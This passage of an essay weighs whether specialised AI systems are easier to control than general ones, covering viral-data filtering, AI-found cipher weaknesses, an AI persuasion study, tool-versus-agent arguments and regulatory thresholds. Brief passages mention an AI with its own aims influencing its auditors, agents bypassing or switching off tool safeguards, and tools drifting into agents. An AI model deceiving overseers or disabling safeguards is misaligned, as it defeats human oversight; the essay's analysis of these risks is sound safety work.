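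Other developers have taken similar precautions. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral genomes, the makers of the protein model ESM3-open also filtered out viral sequences, and the public web server for AlphaFold 3 does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. The paper's model was trained on viruses, but only 0.2 percent of them infect humans, which is one reason its developers judged the risk low.

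The exclusion seemed to work when Evo 2's makers checked it. Prompted for sequences of the missing viruses, the model produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. But a 2025 test by Black and colleagues showed that outsiders could improve some of the abilities the makers had tried to withhold. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out viral data selectively weakened protein models on viruses, but that the protection didn't last against people with relevant data and modest resources. They also note that nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion.

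Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) observe in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the safeguard also weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses in general, so the model is less useful to people developing vaccines. Evo 2's makers can't add a stronger safeguard to the copies people have already downloaded.

### Codebreaking

Cryptography protects online payments and messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

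The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported two smaller findings. One was an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

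The December announcement isn't direct evidence about specialists, because the models behind it were general. But the ability is mathematical, and a system that knew nothing about medicine, law or people would presumably keep most of it. Hubinger's STEM AI, a proposed model that would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, would be less able to deceive its operators because of its ignorance of people, but it might be just as good as a general model at breaking their codes.

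### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinion than a chat about an unrelated subject did.

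| Persuader | Average shift, points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

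In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A brief effect may still be enough to win a donation or a vote. All the participants had volunteered for online studies, so people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently.

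These AI systems were also general models, and arguing about ten different policies takes wide knowledge. A system that raised money for a single charity could be much narrower. It would need to know about the charity and be good at talking to donors, but it wouldn't need to be able to write software or diagnose illness.

### What makes a domain hazardous

These domains differ in how much has to happen before an output does harm. Somebody has to make a toxic molecule or a virus in a laboratory before it can do harm, which gives other people a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. An attack on a cipher can run as soon as somebody has written the program, and a persuasive message takes effect when somebody reads it.

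It also matters whether attack is easier than defence. Suppose a thousand organisations have to replace a broken cipher, and by a certain date each has a 99 percent chance of having done so. The chance that all of them have is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

and on average ten are still exposed. A thief who is willing to rob any of them needs only one.

Timing can help defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that this was the best possible time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already moving to new algorithms. If AI finds a flaw in one of the candidates now, people can drop it before they depend on it. Defence is slower in biology. Trump and colleagues point out that developers can often fix software quickly, while just assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually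 takes longer still.

A third hazard comes from domains that are about people. A persuasive system acts directly on what people believe, so someone who wants to cause harm with it doesn't need a laboratory or a flaw in a computer. Even without misuse, a forecast about people can cause the event it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail makes its customers rush to withdraw their money. Persuasion also weakens the protection that narrowness gives against loss of control. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with aims of its own could influence the people who are supposed to audit it.

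| Domain | What has to happen before harm | Whether attack is easier than defence | Whether the subject is people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | People act on a wrong forecast | The weather isn't an attacker | No |
| Designing molecules | Somebody makes and uses a poison | Often, because victims may have little warning | Only their bodies |
| Designing genomes | Somebody makes and releases a pathogen | Often, because vaccines take time | Only their bodies |
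| Codebreaking | Somebody runs a program | Yes, until nearly everyone has changed systems | No |
| Persuasion | Somebody reads a message | Probably, because readers rarely spot false claims | Yes |

The table doesn't include the number of tasks a system can do. A domain's hazards can also change while the system stays the same. Factoring very large numbers was of little practical use to criminals until people started protecting payments with ciphers that depend on factoring being hard.

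### Matching access to the hazard

Defenders of specialists can reply that people at least know in advance which harms to worry about. A drug-design model might help somebody make a poison, but it won't write a computer virus. A list of the harms a general model could do would be very long and probably never complete. With a short list, developers can decide who should have access to each dangerous ability and what precautions those users must take.

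OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that organisations must apply for access. They must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure settings. OpenAI first offered the model to companies in the United States, and in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

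Developers can restrict one ability of a general model in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but offer its strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers at first. Training data could also have levels of access. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal from researchers at RAND to reserve the most easily misused biological data for legitimate scientists, although restricting public data could slow research.

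Such a list is useful, but a developer can miss important dangers when writing it. Urbina and colleagues had used AI to predict toxicity for years, and they wrote that misuse had never occurred to them until a Swiss institute for protection against chemical and biological weapons invited them to speak about it. Experts can overlook an obvious danger in their own field, so people whose job is to think about attacks need to review the list.

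A list for one system also leaves out what it can do together with another. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from an industry group, describes two ways general agents can make specialist biological tools more dangerous. An agent can help a novice use a tool that normally takes expert training, and it can help an expert combine several tools to do something none of them could do alone. Testing each system separately may miss both dangers. The paper adds that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass them or switch them off.

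Vetting also stops working when people can get the same ability elsewhere, so restricting access mainly delays misuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best restricted ones. In its tests, even the most cautious downloadable model refused fewer than half of the questions about dangerous biology. Codebreaking has a similar problem, because other people can find the same weakness in the mathematics.

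Trump and colleagues argue that the delay is worthwhile only if defenders use it. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to about 50 partners so they could find and fix software flaws. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In biology, defenders could use the time to improve screening of DNA orders or prepare diagnostic tests. But somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and Trump and colleagues worry that developers will favour well-connected institutions over the laboratories and health agencies that could do most to reduce the risk.

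Deciding whom to trust with access is hardest for AI systems that specialize in persuasion. A chemist with approved access to a drug-design model isn't supposed to make poisons, so an inspector can tell proper use from misuse. A political party that uses AI to win votes may be doing nothing illegal, and the harm may come from how well the AI persuades. If only approved parties had access, their advantage over everyone else would grow. Giving every party access would remove that advantage, but the company that runs the system could still decide which positions it can be used to promote.

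## Whether systems stay specialised

A specialised system may be easier to assess and control, but only as long as it stays specialised. People can connect several specialised systems into something with much broader abilities. Competition can push a company to give a narrow system more to do, and people can keep calling a system "medical AI" after it is no longer restricted to medicine.

### General ability from narrow services

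In 2019 Drexler argued that people could get everything they want from a general AI agent without building one. He described a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new services when a customer needed one. He called this *comprehensive AI services*, with "comprehensive" meaning much the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, but no single agent with its own goals would have all of those abilities.

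To work as one system, the collection has to match each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggests using vectors, which are lists of numbers, much as online shops match searches to products. A network gives every service a vector *k* and every incoming task a vector *q*, so that related things point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|),

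which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a weather service has the vector (1, 0), a contract-law service has (0, 1), and a question about whether a storm excuses a late delivery has (0.6, 0.8). The question's similarity is 0.6 with weather and 0.8 with law, so it goes to the law service. Real vectors have between tens and thousands of numbers.

If no existing service fits a task closely enough, the task passes to a service that trains a new one. The collection can therefore keep gaining abilities, and a list of them may be out of date soon after testers finish it.

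Drexler gives several reasons to expect such a collection to be safer than a single agent. Developers can test each component separately and have independent services check one another's work. Training a component hard for one bounded task also makes it less likely to use computation for anything else. But he warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and a customer could order an agent that tries to make as much money as possible.

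He also expected individual systems to remain fairly narrow, and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. But a single language model can now translate, write software and discuss tax law. Many products that look like separate services are the same general model with different instructions, like the five doctor roles in Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. Such a collection looks like the one Drexler described, except that each part has general abilities.

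### A request that needs three specialists

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose making the parts narrow again. They want to train small language models on exercises generated from *knowledge graphs*, databases of linked facts such as which drug inhibits which protein. They call a model that outperforms people in one field a "domain-specific superintelligence", and a coordinated group of such models a "society". Their own experiments focus on building single models, mainly in medicine, and the society is still a proposal. They have applied for patents on some of the methods.

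One of their examples is a supply chain disruption. With some invented details, suppose a storm is heading for the port and a manufacturer asks what to do about this week's deliveries.

1. The coordinator works out that it needs a forecast, a list of shipments and a reading of the contracts, and sends a question to each of three specialists.
2. The weather specialist gives a 70 percent chance that the port will close for two days.
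3. The logistics specialist finds one shipment that would arrive late. Sending it through another port would cost $40,000.
4. The legal specialist reports a $100,000 penalty for late delivery, but says that the contract excuses delays caused by storms.
5. The coordinator recommends waiting, since that appears to cost nothing.

This advice can be wrong even if no specialist made a mistake on the question it received. Suppose the contract excuses only delays that the company couldn't reasonably have avoided. Another port is available, but only the logistics specialist has that information, and only the legal specialist can recognise why it matters. If the coordinator had told the legal specialist about the port, it would have answered that the penalty applies. Waiting would then have an expected cost of 0.7 × $100,000 = $70,000, so the company should pay the $40,000.

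To avoid the mistake, the coordinator has to know enough about contracts to realise that a spare port is relevant. Belova and colleagues recognise that one specialist's question may depend on another's answer, and they want specialists to be able to consult each other. But they describe the coordinator in one passage as a small "general-purpose" model and in another as a model trained on one whole field, such as medicine. The second kind would be narrower, but it couldn't handle the storm, which involves three fields. The society's generality lies in the coordinator and in the ways the specialists can be combined, so testing the specialists alone would miss it.

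Suppose each specialist is right 99 percent of the time, the coordinator divides and combines the work correctly 90 percent of the time, and their failures are independent. The final answer will be right in

0.99³ × 0.9 ≈ 87 percent

of cases. Perfect specialists would raise this only to 90 percent, so testers should concentrate on the coordinator.

Testing groups of specialists is much harder than testing one specialist. A society of 100 specialists contains 161,700 possible groups of three. Showing that each group fails less than once in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 failure-free trials per group, or nearly five billion in total. As with a general model, testers would learn little about rare combinations by drawing requests at random from real use.

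A society is easier to diagnose after a failure than a single large network, because engineers can read the messages between its parts and often find out which one failed. Belova and colleagues also point out that a team can replace one specialist without retraining the others. But the team would still have to retest the others, because a change in one part can cause errors in another, as it did with ECMWF's forecasting network.

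Belova and colleagues propose a final stage that checks the society's answer, for example against clinical guidelines or with a proof checker. This works best within a single field. No guideline covers the combination of a particular storm, shipment and contract, so a checker would need much the same broad knowledge as the coordinator.

The society remains a question answerer as long as the manufacturer decides what to do with its advice. If the manufacturer lets the coordinator book the other port and write to customers, the society becomes a wish granter with broad knowledge and access, even though each specialist is as narrow as before. Belova and colleagues want a person to approve any irreversible physical action. They also describe societies that run their own experiments, update their shared knowledge and add new specialists on demand. Such changes would make earlier tests less informative.

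### Tools and agents

Whether companies keep a person in charge of such decisions depends partly on the cost. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for leaving the decision to people. It appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. A reader reposted this part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

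Karnofsky compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A *tool* then shows the result to a person to consider, while an *agent* carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one. It isn't designed to trick a driver who dislikes the route into taking it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool and that people should expect advanced AI to do so too. His tool is a question answerer that could be completely general.

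Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute, commented on the original post that the objection was incorrect, but admitted that the institute had not yet answered it clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then classed Karnofsky's tools as "planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

People may approve a plan they don't understand. One reader of the repost imagined a tool that finds a plan for peace on earth and invites its user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left alive. A driver can look at a route and roughly predict what will happen, but nobody can do that with a plan for world peace. So separating the plan from the action protects people best when the domain is small enough for them to judge the plan.

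A small domain also helps with a problem described in *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post. If somebody asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. A route planner can't recommend this because its plans consist only of roads.

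#### The cost of keeping a person involved

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will win in the market even if tools are safer. The first reason is speed. If the program takes time *t* to choose an action and a person takes time *h* to approve it, then removing the person makes the process

(*t* + *h*) / *t*

times as fast. If both take 30 seconds, the process becomes twice as fast. If a better program needs only one second, it becomes 31 times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

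The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people played with the help of chess programs. At first they chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked between moves several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

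Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It can also choose which examples to learn from or which experiment to run next. For instance, a medical trial that can stop early often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed number.

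This argument is about performance. The same reasoning counts against agents on safety, because an agent can make every mistake a tool can make and then act on it. Many of the "actions" Branwen lists also happen inside the computation, such as attention, which lets a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input. A weather model can use attention and still only produce forecasts.

A system can also face pressure to act without facing pressure to become general. The plasma controller at the DIII-D tokamak sends thousands of commands a second, too many for anyone to approve individually, but it is still very narrow. Pressure to become general comes mainly from requests that cross fields, such as the one about the storm, and from the convenience of maintaining one system instead of twenty.

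#### Reasons to build tools anyway

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that someone reckless enough to release an untested agent to gain power would probably ignore any theory of how to make it safe. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching such agents.

Drexler thinks competition will push people to hand over some decisions to AI systems more than others. A moment's delay can be damaging in a battle or a market, so people there will be tempted to let AI systems act on their own. Speed matters less in choosing a long-term strategy. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior people will probably want to keep their authority. This is somewhat reassuring, because many fast tasks are narrow. But trading is fast too, and a trading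 program may learn to influence the people it deals with.

Defenders of research on oracles can accept that agents have a commercial advantage, because a safe oracle could still help researchers design a safe agent and would only have to stay useful until then. Another view is that prediction and action will be handled separately, with most of the intelligence in large networks trained to predict fixed data and a thinner layer on top that acts. A lot would then depend on who can add that layer, which takes only a few lines of code in chess.

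For general language models, Branwen's forecast has proved right. Companies first sold them mainly as question answerers, then connected them to browsers and computers. They did this because users want agents, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Karnofsky's picture still fits satellite navigation and weather forecasting, where the user or the forecaster decides what to do.

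Belova and colleagues think that costs will favour specialists. They propose choosing the model with the highest value of

*P* / (*E* + *λC*),

where *P* is performance in the domain, *E* is energy use, *C* is economic cost, and *λ* reflects the limits on where the model has to run. If a general model scores 90 with a total cost of 10, its value is 9. A specialist that scores 80 with a cost of 1 has a value of 80, so it wins easily. But a nearly useless model that scores 10 with a cost of 0.1 would beat both, with a value of 100. The formula needs a minimum standard of performance, and in medicine that standard may be high enough to rule out the cheap specialist.

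Narrow models should do best where computing power is scarce, such as on a farmer's phone with no internet connection. A company that already pays for a general model has less reason to buy a narrow one.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft's programme shows how hard it is for a company to keep its systems specialised when it also wants a product for everyone. Suleyman announced the programme in November 2025 under the name "humanist superintelligence" and said that its systems would "tend towards the domain specific". He wrote that the approach "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because Microsoft envisages a series of focused systems.

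The first of three areas of application Suleyman named is an AI companion for everyone who wants one. It would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported. It would adapt to each person's life, push back when that was in the person's interest, and tailor lessons to every student. To do this, it would have to know most school subjects and a good deal about its user's work and feelings, which would make it a generalist by any of the usual measures.

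The companion also lacks the features that make some specialists easy to control. It would model people in detail and talk to them every day, so it would have the knowledge and opportunity to influence them. Suleyman says companions should support human connection and not replace it, but that is an aim for how the system behaves and doesn't limit what it is able to do.

The second area, medicine, is closer to a single domain, although its main example, MAI-DxO, runs on a general model. The third, clean energy, includes batteries, electricity grids, manufacturing, carbon removal and fusion. A fusion controller could be extremely narrow, but a system that designed new batteries and also reorganised supply chains would need specialists in several fields or a general model.

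The claim that the challenges are "less severe" is therefore plausible for some systems Microsoft might build, but not for the companion. Suleyman supports it by describing what the company intends, without evidence from a finished system. He also wants "real restrictions on autonomy", which could make even a general companion safer. But the companion is meant to help people get things done, so customers will have a reason to want those restrictions loosened.

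Microsoft's releases are mixed evidence on whether its systems will stay specialised. In August 2025, before the announcement, it began public tests of MAI-1-preview, a general language model intended partly for its assistant Copilot. In April 2026 it released separate models for transcribing speech, producing speech and making images. The narrow outputs of these three models fit the announcement better, but a companion that talks to its user would also need to transcribe and produce speech.

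Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and says that companies and governments will have to coordinate. If they coordinate through legislation, it will have to define which systems count as general.

### Where rules draw the line

QwQ-Med-3, a medical model that Belova and colleagues describe, would be a good test of such rules if a company wanted to sell it as a medical specialist. Its developers fine-tuned a general language model with 32 billion parameters on about 24,000 medical reasoning exercises. Its purpose is narrow, but it probably kept most of the general model's other abilities.

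#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition applies however the developer markets the model, even as a specialised medical tool.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough numerical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can make images or video from text. A model that passes this test is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The usual estimate for the number of operations is

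6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

The general model behind QwQ-Med-3 belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family and learned from about 18 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴.

That is about 35 times the threshold. Since QwQ-Med-3 writes text and probably still handles many subjects, it would count as general-purpose.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a model developer, as a rough rule, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If each medical exercise had 4,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is tens of thousands of times higher. Most of the duties for the model would therefore stay with Alibaba, although the medical company might have separate duties for its product.

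Under the Act, a firm also becomes responsible for an AI system as if it had developed a high-risk one when it takes a system that wasn't classed as high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. The rule therefore covers later changes of use, which a label given at the time of sale can't do.

#### Proposals to restrict general systems

Keep the Future Human defines narrow AI as a system that is trained for one task or family of tasks and can't transfer what it has learned. It defines a general-purpose system as one that can adapt to tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. By these definitions, QwQ-Med-3 is general-purpose if it can still write a decent business letter.

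The same list has a third category, "tool AI", which can combine narrow and general-purpose AI as long as people have "guaranteed control" over the result. QwQ-Med-3 might qualify, but that would depend on what the company connected it to, and assessors would have to establish that people's control was guaranteed. Aguirre's proposed liability law would also apply differently depending on how the model is used. The model has little autonomy on its own, but a customer could increase it considerably by letting the model carry out its own plans.

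The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a much higher threshold. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. QwQ-Med-3 is far below that level. The prohibition would also allow a superhuman medical specialist or a superhuman codebreaker, because each outperforms people in only one field.

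A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) would restrict AI systems mainly by the computation used to train them. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An international body could make exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The medical model QwQ-Med-3 exceeded the limit in training, so it would need an exception. But exempting a medical model that kept all its general abilities would allow what the treaty is meant to restrict, so the inspectors would have to test it outside medicine first.

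#### Rules for combinations

Most of these definitions apply to a single model or training run, which makes groups of specialised models hard to classify. Suppose a developer trains 100 small models, each with 3 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. Training one model takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, which is below the Commission's threshold of 10²³. Training all 100 takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴, slightly more than training the general model behind QwQ-Med-3 took.

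The AI Act defines general-purpose *systems* as those built on a general-purpose model. The developer could argue that the society contains no such model, even if it can answer questions on a hundred subjects. The threshold is only indicative, so regulators could reply that the coordinator is general-purpose despite its size. The draft treaty would handle this case better, because each of the 100 training runs is large enough to require monitoring.

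Regulators could instead classify the whole connected system by what it can do. They would then have to decide where one system ends and another begins. Belova and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent working with an insurer's agent and an agent on the patient's phone to arrange an appointment, with no single company running the exchange. Each company could truthfully describe its own agent as narrow, and the combined system might exist only until the appointment was booked.
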